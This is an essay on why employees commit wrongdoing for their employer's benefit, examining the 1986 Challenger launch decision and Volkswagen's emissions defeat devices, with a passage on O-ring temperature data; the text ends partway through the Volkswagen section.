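# Why employees take part in harmful projects out of loyalty: the Challenger launch and the Volkswagen defeat devices

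## Wrongdoing for an employer rather than for oneself

Employees sometimes break the law or endanger other people to benefit the organisation they work for. An accountant may shred files before an investigation, or an engineer may sign a certificate he knows is false, even though the money and reputation at stake are the company's. Psychologists and sociologists study this conduct because personal gain, the usual explanation for crime, doesn't explain it well. Many of these employees have secure jobs and no share in the proceeds. If the truth comes out, they can lose their jobs, and some go to prison.

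On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold might stop the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rocket joints, from holding back hot gas. Thiokol's managers first backed the warning and then withdrew it. NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in freezing weather the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

Volkswagen engineers could not build a diesel engine that was both clean enough for American law and attractive to American buyers. From 2006 they developed a defeat device, software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The company put such software into about 585,000 vehicles sold in the United States, according to the statement of facts it agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017. Regulators made the fraud public in September 2015.

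James Liang had been an engineer at Volkswagen since 1983 and helped to calibrate the cars. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison. *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (The Wall Street Journal, 2017) reports that his lawyer told the court Liang was "not a greedy man" and had acted from "a misguided loyalty to his employer". A defence lawyer who wants a short sentence has every reason to say this. But the prosecutors also said that Volkswagen had lost its ethical moorings "in pursuit of increased market share and corporate profits", gains that belonged to the company and not to Liang.

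### The amoral calculator

The most widely accepted account of corporate crime leaves out loyalty. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), using a term she credits to Robert Kagan and John Scholz, the "amoral calculator". It holds that managers in competitive firms break a rule when the extra benefit to the firm exceeds the penalty they expect, allowing for the chance of delaying or escaping it. In the simplest form, a manager breaks the rule whenever G > p × F, where G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is its size. For example, a manager would accept a one-in-ten risk of a $50 million fine to save $10 million, because the expected fine is only $5 million. The account implies that larger fines or catching more offenders would reduce corporate crime.

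There is some evidence for the model. Vaughan cites Gilbert Geis's 1967 study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment, whose executives said they had known that the collusion was illegal and harmful. She also cites the Ford Pinto case, in which company documents compared the cost of redesigning a car with a money value for the lives that would be lost if the design stayed the same. At Volkswagen, too, staff showed a supervisor in April 2014 an estimate of what the company might have to pay per vehicle if American regulators discovered the defeat device, which was then about eight years old.

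Outside such famous cases, there is little evidence that wrongdoers weigh costs and benefits. Vaughan reports that Peter Grabosky found a careful weighing of the two in only two of 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies. Sally Simpson concluded from interviews that managers mostly "do not think in deterrence terms". Some surveys with invented scenarios did find a deterrent effect in some situations, but the researchers had told respondents that the act was a violation and spelled out the penalties, which hardly ever happens in an office. The evidence in favour also has a weakness, because it comes from what people said or wrote for other purposes rather than from observing the decisions as they were made.

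A more basic difficulty is that G belongs to the firm. The engineer who calibrates the software does not receive the market share, but he may well serve the prison sentence. If he weighed only his own small gain against his own liberty, he would usually refuse. Since he does not refuse, either he has private gains or losses that an outsider overlooks, such as a promotion or the threat of dismissal, or he treats the company's gain as his own. We cannot tell which from the model. Vaughan makes the related objection that theories of this kind take people's preferences as given and consider only the consequences of acting on them, so they do not address how an employee came to want what the company wants. The model also assumes that the offender knows he is offending, but in a large organisation each person may carry out one legitimate-looking step of a process that is illegal as a whole.

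### Unethical pro-organisational behaviour

The management scholars Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham gave this conduct its current name, unethical pro-organisational behaviour, in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (2011). They define it as actions "intended to promote the effective functioning of the organization or its members" that also violate "core societal values, mores, laws, or standards of proper conduct".

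One part is that the employee must intend to help the organisation or people in it, whether or not he succeeds. *Moving Beyond Initiative* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that this depends on motive rather than outcome. Volkswagen's fraud can still count as an attempt to help the company, although Fortune (2017) reported that it had cost as much as $30 billion by the end of 2017.

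The act must also break a standard that society at large recognises. According to *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, breaking a rule that one particular group has made for itself is not enough. Conversely, a practice that everyone in a department accepts can still be unethical, and this matters more for large organisations. The same paper gives the example of the engineering firm Siemens, whose employees paid bribes to win contracts. An Italian manager there defended the payments as being in the company's interest, saying that if Siemens had refused to pay, it would have lost the business and "a foot in the door in the Italian market". Silence can also qualify, for instance when an employee withholds facts that a customer or regulator needs.

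Theft from an employer also breaks a wider standard, but thieves intend to take from the organisation, and saboteurs intend to damage it. Researchers classify both theft and sabotage as counterproductive work behaviour. Bingham complained in BYU Marriott School of Management's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love* that press coverage and most research on ethics had concentrated on such employees. He was interested in those who lie to customers or shred documents for the company's sake "even when these actions may jeopardize their own positions".

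The definition also excludes honest error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a salesperson who knowingly sells a defective product to save the company money meets the definition, but one who is unaware of the defect does not, even though the sale may serve the company. *Research on the consequences of employees’ unethical pro-organizational behavior* excludes carelessness as well, which makes the definition harder to apply to Challenger.

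### Applying the definition to Volkswagen and Challenger

Volkswagen is close to a textbook example of wrongdoing for an employer, and *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior* uses it as one. In the agreed statement of facts, the company admitted that supervisors knew the cars failed American standards and that software was cheating the test, and that they hid both from the regulators. It also admitted that its employees had acted "at least in part, for the benefit of" Volkswagen. That phrase is weak evidence of the employees' motives, because the lawyers needed it to establish liability. Under American law, a company answers for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. There is stronger evidence that people at Volkswagen knew about the cheating. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW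 managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reported that a German court convicted four former Volkswagen executives of fraud in May 2025.

The entitlement paper uses a stricter definition, which counts the behaviour only when it is discretionary, meaning that no supervisor has ordered it and no job description requires it. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to the device in the autumn of 2006, and a head of engine development then told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. His decision fits the strict definition, but the work of the engineers who objected and then complied fits it less well. Wang and colleagues think this definition is far too narrow, and they add a compulsory form, in which the employee acts under outside pressure and does not believe in what he is doing. Without some such extension, the concept would cover the people who gave the instructions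 at Volkswagen but exclude many of those who carried them out.

In the Challenger case, the managers' intention is easier to establish than whether they knew they were breaking a standard. They wanted the shuttle programme to succeed and keep to its schedule, and there is no sign that anyone wished it harm.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called the launch decision "flawed". According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, so the definition does not cover them. It could still cover the managers lower down, at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who did know. The commission thought that even these managers had apparently not believed, in the reviews before the flight, that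 the O-ring damage was critical. However, NASA had officially listed the seal since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and the engineers' warning on the evening before the launch was about cold, with which there was little experience.

After years of archival research, Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She argues that actions the commission had taken for violations in fact followed NASA's own procedures. That does not quite settle whether the launch was unethical pro-organisational behaviour, which is defined by society's standards, because an agency can follow its own procedures and still expose people to a danger that outsiders would never accept. She also argues that, over years of flights, the managers had come to believe sincerely that the risk was acceptable. If she is right, they made an error, perhaps a culpable one, but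 Challenger is not a case of unethical pro-organisational behaviour. It is such a case if some of them suspected that the seals might fail and approved the launch to satisfy a customer or a superior. The answer depends on what a handful of people believed on one evening, and much of the evidence for that is what they said after the accident had killed seven people.

### What "no personal gain" can mean

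Almost everyone who does wrong for an employer gets something in return. They draw a salary, and they may also be promoted, win the regard of colleagues or keep their job. *Effect of Job Insecurity on Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* deals with this by separating direct from indirect benefits. The act should directly benefit the organisation, but the employee may well expect an indirect benefit, such as protection from dismissal.

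Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, found that strong identification with the employer was associated with wrongdoing on its behalf among people who also believed that good treatment deserves repayment. They therefore allow that such employees may be anticipating "a future reward from their organization", in which case they are acting partly for themselves. The entitlement paper goes further and includes the wish for status among the motives. An employee who owns shares in the company can also serve its interests and his own economic interests by the same act, as Yin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *When ownership stakes pull in different directions*.

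"Without personal gain" is a matter of degree, and the phrase is useful only if it means that whatever the employee gains comes through the company, either because it prospers or because it rewards him. An engineer who falsifies a result and keeps his ordinary salary fits this definition, but a purchasing manager who pockets a bribe does not. The engineer's honest colleagues earn the same salary, so his pay is a reason to do wrong only if refusing would have put it at risk. An executive whose bonus depends on the sales that a fraud makes possible is somewhere in between, and the larger the bonus, the less we need loyalty to explain what he did.

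In the Volkswagen prosecutions, two participants in the same scheme were described as having very different motives. Judge Sean Cox, who sentenced Liang, also sentenced Oliver Schmidt, an executive who had run the company's environment and engineering office in Michigan, to seven years in prison. According to Fortune, Cox told Schmidt that he had seen the affair as "your opportunity to shine … and climb the corporate ladder at VW". A judge's remark at sentencing and a defence lawyer's plea are both inferences about motive, and either man may have had more than one. According to the statement of facts, the employees who deleted files in 2015 did so to protect both Volkswagen and themselves.

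### Identification, loyalty, obedience and fear

If private profit is not the main reason, several others remain, and everyday speech tends to call all of them loyalty.

Organisational identification is the degree to which people define themselves as members of an organisation and take its successes and failures personally. A standard questionnaire asks employees whether they agree that "My organization's successes are my successes". Identifying with an organisation does not commit a person to any particular conduct. *A contingency perspective of pro-organizational motives, unethical pro-organizational behavior* observes that the same attachment that leads a salesperson to exaggerate a product's merits may lead him to defend the firm against unfair criticism. It might also lead someone to report a fraud, out of shame at what the company has become.

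Loyalty is a willingness to put the interests of a person, team or organisation first, even at a cost to oneself or to outsiders. It often grows out of identification but can exist without it. For example, an employee who feels no attachment to the company may still cover for a manager who once stood by him.

An obedient employee acts because someone with authority has told him to, and he may think the instruction is wrong. A frightened employee acts to avoid a penalty, such as dismissal or a stalled career, and he may detest the company.

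Four engineers might each switch on the same illegal function in the same software for different reasons. The first wants the company's new car to succeed because he thinks of it as his own, the second does not want to let his team down, the third has been told to do it, and the fourth has a mortgage and fears losing his job. The code would look the same in each case, and the difference would appear only if circumstances changed. If the order were withdrawn, the third engineer would stop, while the first might carry on unasked. If the fourth were guaranteed his job, he might well refuse.

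Wang and colleagues sort such motives using self-determination theory, which divides the reasons for intentional action into autonomous ones, which people endorse as their own, and controlled ones, which they experience as pressure. Identification is autonomous and fear of punishment is controlled. Obedience can be either, since people also obey orders that they agree with. Acting from fear may not fit the definition, however, if "intended" is read strictly. The salesperson who passes on a defective product to escape a superior's anger is protecting himself, and the company's profit is only his means of doing so. Wang and colleagues still count this as pro-organisational.

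In real cases the motives are seldom so separate. Liang's lawyer said that his client "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty", which suggests both obedience and loyalty. Liang had by then spent more than thirty years with Volkswagen and had moved his family to another country for the company, so he may also have feared losing his position. The court did not have to choose among these explanations, because he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which does not require any particular motive.

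## How the Challenger launch was approved

Several of the men who approved the launch had known for years that the seal did not work as its designers had intended. This is relevant to whether they made an honest mistake.

### The joint and the cold

Each booster rocket was a steel tube built from four segments filled with solid fuel. Crews stacked the segments at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, sliding the rim of each one into a slot in the rim of the next. Two O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint. The primary ring had to hold back the gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

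The rings relied on the rocket's own pressure to seal properly. At ignition the hot gas pressed on the putty, the putty squeezed the air behind it, and the air pushed the primary ring into the gap between the two pieces of metal. This had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the same pressure also bent the joint. Thiokol had calculated that the bending would close the gap, but when its engineers pressurized a test case with water in 1977, the gap opened. In flight it was fully open about 0.6 seconds after ignition, according to the Rogers Commission. If the ring did not spring back fast enough to fill the widening gap, gas would rush past and burn the rubber before it could seal, which engineers called blow-by.

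Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold seal to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His colleague Arnold Thompson had measured the effect early in 1985. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) describe how Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then drew the plates slightly apart at a speed meant to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when Thompson ended the test after ten minutes.

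The commission estimated that the temperature of the joint that failed on Challenger was about 28°F, plus or minus five degrees, though elsewhere in its report it used 31°F. In tests after the accident, a tightly fitting joint did not seal at all at 25°F and sealed reliably without blow-by only at 55°F or above. The fit of the segments and the condition of the putty also contributed to the failure. Smoke appeared at the joint less than a second after ignition, flame was visible by 58 seconds, and the shuttle broke up at about 73 seconds.

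### Damage on earlier flights

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Engineers who took apart the recovered boosters found O-ring damage after the second shuttle flight and, from 1984, after most flights. The worst or most informative cases are below. Crews assembled the "field joints" at the launch site, and one of these joints failed on Challenger. The nozzle joint, at the exhaust end, has a separate design.

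| Launch | O-ring temperature | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Primary ring in a field joint eroded by 0.053 inches, the deepest in any field joint before Challenger |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Primary rings eroded in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Gas past the primary rings in two field joints; heat reached a secondary ring for the first time |
| April 1985 | 75°F | Primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring was eroded too |
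| October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past the primary rings in two field joints |
| January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, two weeks before Challenger |

The January 1985 flight followed a record cold spell in Florida. Boisjoly inspected the joints and found the grease between the rings black "just like coal", which meant a lot of gas had got through. Thiokol told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, that low temperature had made such leaks more likely, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's managers then reduced an 18-page analysis of the problem to a single chart for NASA headquarters and left out temperature.

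Thiokol discovered the April damage in June, and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal bar on further flights until someone had either solved the problem or given a good reason why it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger.

Boisjoly was more alarmed. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a full-time team to work on the seals. In his account for the Online Ethics Center, he says that his boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that few people saw it before he read it to the commission. Lund set up a team in August, but its members complained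 that they could not get help from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motor, began an October report with "HELP!" He told colleagues on the team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had raised this more widely, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Even the people working on a repair helped to play the problem down. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had yet found a solution. Brian Russell, a member of the seal team, had drafted the reasons for closing it. When the commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

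### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

NASA postponed the launch on 27 January because of high winds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission that at two that afternoon he had reported that he knew of no obstacle on the booster side. Half an hour later in Utah, Ebeling heard how cold the night would be and called the seal engineers together. He then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who passed on a forecast of about 26°F at launch time. McDonald asked for Lund to be involved and for a recommended launch temperature. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

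In a short first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz did not alert him.

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m., with 34 people on the line. Fourteen were at Thiokol's plant in Utah. They included Jerald Mason, the senior executive there, three vice-presidents (Lund, Joseph Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins), and the engineers Boisjoly, Thompson, Ebeling and Russell. Fifteen were at Marshall in Alabama, where George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering, was the most senior. The other five were at Kennedy: Mulloy, Reinartz, McDonald and two resident managers, one from Marshall and one from Thiokol.

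Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would take longer to seal and that the secondary ring might not stop the leak. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but he knew that the forecast was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Lund then presented the conclusion that they should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

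Mulloy asked Kilminster, who ran the booster programme and was his usual contact, for his own recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice. Mulloy replied that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning NASA had used to justify flying since 1982. According to both Boisjoly and McDonald, Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. Hardy himself said he had been "somewhat appalled", and only at how Thiokol interpreted some of the data. But he added that he would not launch if the contractor was against it.

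Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights under the old ones. Newspapers quoted him as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context and he did not think people outside Kennedy had heard him. He had a point about the rule, because 53°F was only the lowest temperature on past flights, and nobody had shown that the seals became unsafe there. McDonald said he could see why NASA objected to 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature at which he thought anyone could claim the motor was qualified.

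Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Before Thiokol left the line, McDonald reminded Kilminster of Hardy's argument that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took the comment as support for launching. McDonald spent the next half-hour arguing for a delay with the NASA managers at Kennedy.

### Thiokol's private discussion

Boisjoly testified that Mason opened the discussion by saying that they needed to make a management decision. Mason remembered the conversation as technical, and said the important new point was a test in which an O-ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint. The test was relevant if gas slowly eroded a ring that had already sealed, but much less relevant if the ring was too stiff to seal. The nozzle ring that never sealed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches.

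Thompson went up to the managers with a pad and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw that he was not convincing them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the cold flight and the warm one, then stopped as well. No engineer spoke in favour of launching.

Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Wiggins made the decision without asking the engineers to vote. According to the Online Ethics Center, Lund, who had presented the advice against flying, "voted to fly". Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready, and that he had never before met such resistance to a warning. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol could not. He recognised this reversal of the burden of proof only some days later, though Boisjoly had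 felt it during the call.

At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, and Kilminster read out the case for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, including Boisjoly, who was in the room. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. In the fax that Kilminster signed, Thiokol acknowledged that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive. Thiokol also argued that the primary ring could survive three times the worst previous erosion and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. However, when NASA listed the seal as critical in 1982, it warned that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened.

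McDonald refused to sign the recommendation at Kennedy, so the signature came from Utah. Mulloy told the commission that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. But McDonald certainly opposed the launch. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to stand before a board of inquiry and explain why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. He also argued for waiting because there was ice on the launch pad and the seas were too rough for the recovery ships to reach the boosters. The managers answered that these problems were not his concern, but that they would pass them on.

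At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the recovery ships and the ice, and did not mention the O-rings.

### What the participants knew and what they risked

In 1973, NASA chose Thiokol for the booster contract, then valued at about $800 million, largely because of the company's low costs. On 22 July 1985, Boisjoly warned that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem. A further contract with NASA was pending in January 1986. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

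The evidence that commercial pressure swayed the managers is circumstantial. In the testimony the commission quotes about the private discussion, the managers talk about O-rings and never mention the contract. Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks "didn't make that much difference" to him, but he would probably have said so even if they had. A failed launch would also have hurt Thiokol far more than a day's delay, so a manager who thought only of the company's interests and took the engineers seriously would have waited. Commercial pressure therefore explains the decision only if it also made the managers less willing to believe the engineers' warning.

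Lund had the best chance to stop the launch. He had received Boisjoly's memo, and in August 1985 he had written that a leak at any of the joints "would be catastrophic". He needed only to repeat his earlier recommendation, because Kilminster had said he would follow the engineers and Hardy had said he would follow Thiokol. Lund risked annoying his superior and an important customer, but nobody testified that his job was threatened. He explained that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

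**Mason** had heard every objection and had the authority to let the first recommendation stand. As head of the Utah operation, he also had the most to lose if relations with NASA worsened. **Kilminster** had signed a certificate on 9 January that the boosters were ready to fly, with no mention of O-ring trouble. To insist on a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, he would have had to qualify a document he had signed less than three weeks earlier. Much less is known about **Wiggins**, who hardly appears in the testimony.

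**Boisjoly and Thompson** knew more about the seals than anyone who made the decision. They could have spoken when Reinartz asked for objections, but they would have had to contradict their own managers in front of the customer. Boisjoly did not think he should. He testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that there was "no point" in doing more. This was a kind of loyalty, though more to the division of labour between engineers and managers than to the company's profits. **McDonald** had a copy of the July memo and had signed the December request to close the O-ring problem. He did more than anyone else that night to oppose the launch, but he did not go over Reinartz's head to Aldrich. His and Boisjoly's careers both later suffered because of their testimony.

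At NASA, **Mulloy** knew of the earlier damage and of his own waivers. Accepting a temperature limit would have raised doubts about flights he had already approved. He could have told Aldrich about the dispute without overruling anyone, and when a commissioner asked why he had not, he said that it was a matter for his own level and had been resolved. **Reinartz** had even less excuse, because Lovingood had advised him to warn Aldrich before the main call began. **Hardy** had received a memo in 1979 in which a Marshall engineer called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable". He could have asked why Thiokol had changed its mind in half an hour, and whether its engineers agreed.

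### How strong the evidence was

The engineers' argument rested mainly on two flights. The coldest launch, in January 1985, had the worst blow-by, but an October launch at 75°F had blow-by too. The managers concluded that temperature made no clear difference. Boisjoly answered that the October soot was grey and covered a much shorter stretch of the joint, so less gas had escaped. He had seen both joints himself, but he had no measurements he could use to predict the blow-by at 28°F.

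Other results were mixed. Thiokol had fired four motors on the ground with their O-rings at between 47°F and 50°F, and none had leaked. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, but he conceded to Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, that these had not used a real joint. Thompson's experiment suggested that the cold would be dangerous, but taken literally it also predicted trouble at 75°F, and most warm flights had come back with undamaged field joints.

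Nobody presented the full flight record that night. When the commission did, it found damage to field joints on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is strong for so few flights.

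The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the record more formally in 1989, using 23 flights. They fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of damage change in a straight line with temperature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

Here p is the probability of damage, t is the temperature, and a and b are estimated from the flights. They found strong evidence that cold increased the damage. They then estimated the risk that the damage would lead to a catastrophic failure of a field joint, and put it at 13% or more for a launch at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, so the curve had to be extended beyond the data.

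Probably no one had a plot of the damaged flights against temperature that night, since other accounts of the charts mention temperatures for only two flights. The three statisticians, however, say in their introduction that such a plot played an important part in the discussion. Cherry reprints the introduction in *Challenger*, a teaching sheet from the University of Waterloo. The plot is misleading because it leaves out the undamaged flights, nearly all of which were warm. Without them, the points form a rough U and temperature seems not to matter.

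Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers in his book *Visual Explanations*. According to Tufte, none of their 13 charts properly related temperature to damage, and the engineers left out the temperatures of 22 of the 24 flights. He plotted damage against temperature for every flight on a single graph and argued that with this graph in front of them, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger".

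Boisjoly co-wrote the reply, so it is partly a defence of his own conduct. Robison and colleagues say that the engineers had asked for the temperatures needed for Tufte's graph but did not have them. They also say that Tufte plotted the wrong thing, because his damage score adds erosion, heating and blow-by, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. He also put O-ring temperatures and air temperatures on the same axis, though the two can differ a good deal. When the January 1985 flight took off, the air was at 64°F and the rings were at about 53°F.

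The reply is convincing about what the engineers could have drawn in an afternoon, but less so about the preceding year, when neither Thiokol nor NASA had analysed the flight history by temperature, as the Rogers Commission pointed out. Boisjoly and Thompson had been asking for more data on cold O-rings since October, so those who controlled the work were at least as much at fault as the engineers.

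Tufte is probably also too confident that a better graph would have stopped the launch. Even with a 13% risk of disaster, the flight would probably have succeeded, and the managers had asked the engineers to show that it would fail.

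## How Volkswagen engineers built and concealed the defeat device

Volkswagen's engineers knew their diesel cars would pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, because they had programmed them to do so. The people who argued over the Challenger launch, by contrast, disagreed about what the cold would do to the seals.

Most of the public evidence about their work comes from the statement of facts attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen. The company accepted these facts as true, which makes them better evidence than an accusation. However, its lawyers agreed the wording, and the six supervisors identified by the letters A to F all ranked below the management board. Prosecutors gave names, quoted internal emails and accused the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in the Department of Justice's *Fifth Superseding Indictment* (2018). These are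 allegations, and Winterkorn has firmly denied responsibility in court, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025).

### The engine and the American limit

In 1998 the United States adopted much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and irritate the lungs. Manufacturers had to begin meeting the limits in 2004 and comply fully by the 2007 model year. The limits were especially hard to meet with diesel engines, which produce more NOx and soot than petrol engines. The car's computer can hold these emissions down, but according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, this sometimes reduces performance or efficiency.

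In about 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a new 2.0-litre diesel engine, the EA 189, for a project called US'07. According to Fortune, Volkswagen hoped to overtake Toyota, and selling diesels in America was an important goal. James Liang, the engineer whose lawyer later spoke of misguided loyalty, worked on the engine. In his *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice, he admitted that he and his colleagues soon realised the engine could not meet the new emissions limits and also satisfy customers.

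Volkswagen admitted much the same. This is weaker than claiming that a clean diesel was impossible. Neither Liang nor the company specified what an EA 189 without the defeat device would have lacked, though fuel economy was probably part of it. The company advertised the cars' fuel economy, which the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy* attributes to the defeat device.

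The conflict is easier to see in the 3.0-litre engine that Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi was developing at the same time. It cleaned its exhaust with AdBlue, a solution of urea and water. Injecting enough AdBlue in everyday driving would have required more frequent service visits and a bigger tank, which would have taken up luggage space. Audi's engineers instead programmed the car to use less AdBlue outside the test. Audi could apparently have sold a legal but less convenient car. Volkswagen, too, could have sold a less attractive diesel or stayed out of the American diesel market.

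### How the software recognised a test

American regulators tested new cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. Volkswagen's software recognised these cycles and switched to a second mode with much weaker pollution controls at all other times. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called this mode a "road calibration", according to *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020).

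Software that adjusts pollution controls is sometimes legal. For example, a manufacturer may need to reduce the controls briefly to protect the engine. But it has to describe and justify every such function when it applies for permission to sell the car. Volkswagen's supervisors knew the EPA would refuse permission if they disclosed their software.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes identifying the emissions test and turning off the controls outside it as a "trivial software engineering task", because there was a single, precisely defined test. The basic idea was simple, but Volkswagen's engineers spent years making it work. The US Department of Justice's indictment of Liang (2016) cited a project update from October 2007 in which an employee reported that the engine still failed the American standards even when the software recognised the drive cycle.

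About 500,000 of the 585,000 American cars had the 2.0-litre engine. Nearly all the others were larger Audi, Volkswagen and Porsche models with the 3.0-litre engine. The fraud extended beyond America. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that a German court held one former engineer responsible for fraud in the sale of nearly three million cars.

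Volkswagen admitted that its cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx as American law allowed, and independent road tests found up to about 40 times the limit. These figures are peaks, so we cannot calculate the total excess pollution by multiplying them by the number of cars.

### The decision to cheat, 2006–2007

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, which already had software with two modes. On 17 May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that the Audi function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that it was designed to detect and defeat the test, and that they could "absolutely not" use it like this for US'07. The engineer may have objected to cheating itself, or only to cheating that a regulator would easily recognise.

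During 2006 the supervisor of the project's engineers authorised them to use the defeat device, although some employees doubted that it was proper. Lower-ranking engineers objected that autumn, and their immediate supervisors supported them. In about November, employees explained to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand what the software did and why they needed it. He told them to continue and not get caught, without addressing the objection.

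By then it would already have been awkward to withdraw. According to Liang's indictment, he and other employees had met the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in early October 2006 and presented the EA 189 as an engine that would meet the new limits.

The engineers did not immediately give up on building a compliant engine. IAV, an outside engineering firm, admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that its engineers met with Volkswagen's on 5 and 6 February 2007 to discuss whether they could solve the technical problems. Some of those present may have thought of the defeat device as a stopgap. But on 19 and 21 March, Liang attended meetings where his colleagues described the emission controls in detail to the EPA and CARB and deliberately left out the device. According to dpa-AFX, the judge at the German trial said the company did not later try to phase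 it out.

The technical problems and disagreements continued through 2007. On 5 October Jens Hadler, the new head of engine development, led a heated meeting about the project. He authorised the team to go on, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the defeat device. It is hard to tell how much of the opposition was moral this time, since the dispute had grown out of technical difficulties and the device was not yet working properly.

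Prosecutors allege that less than two weeks later Hadler received a draft slide describing the software and replied that they should "never present this anywhere". In November he emailed colleagues photos of himself with the governor of California at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel". A German court convicted him in 2025.

### Making the device more precise, 2008–2014

The EPA approved the first cars in 2008. In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars on the road. In test mode, the cars met the legal emissions limits. Engineers suspected that the failing cars were staying in that mode during ordinary driving, which put too much stress on the exhaust system.

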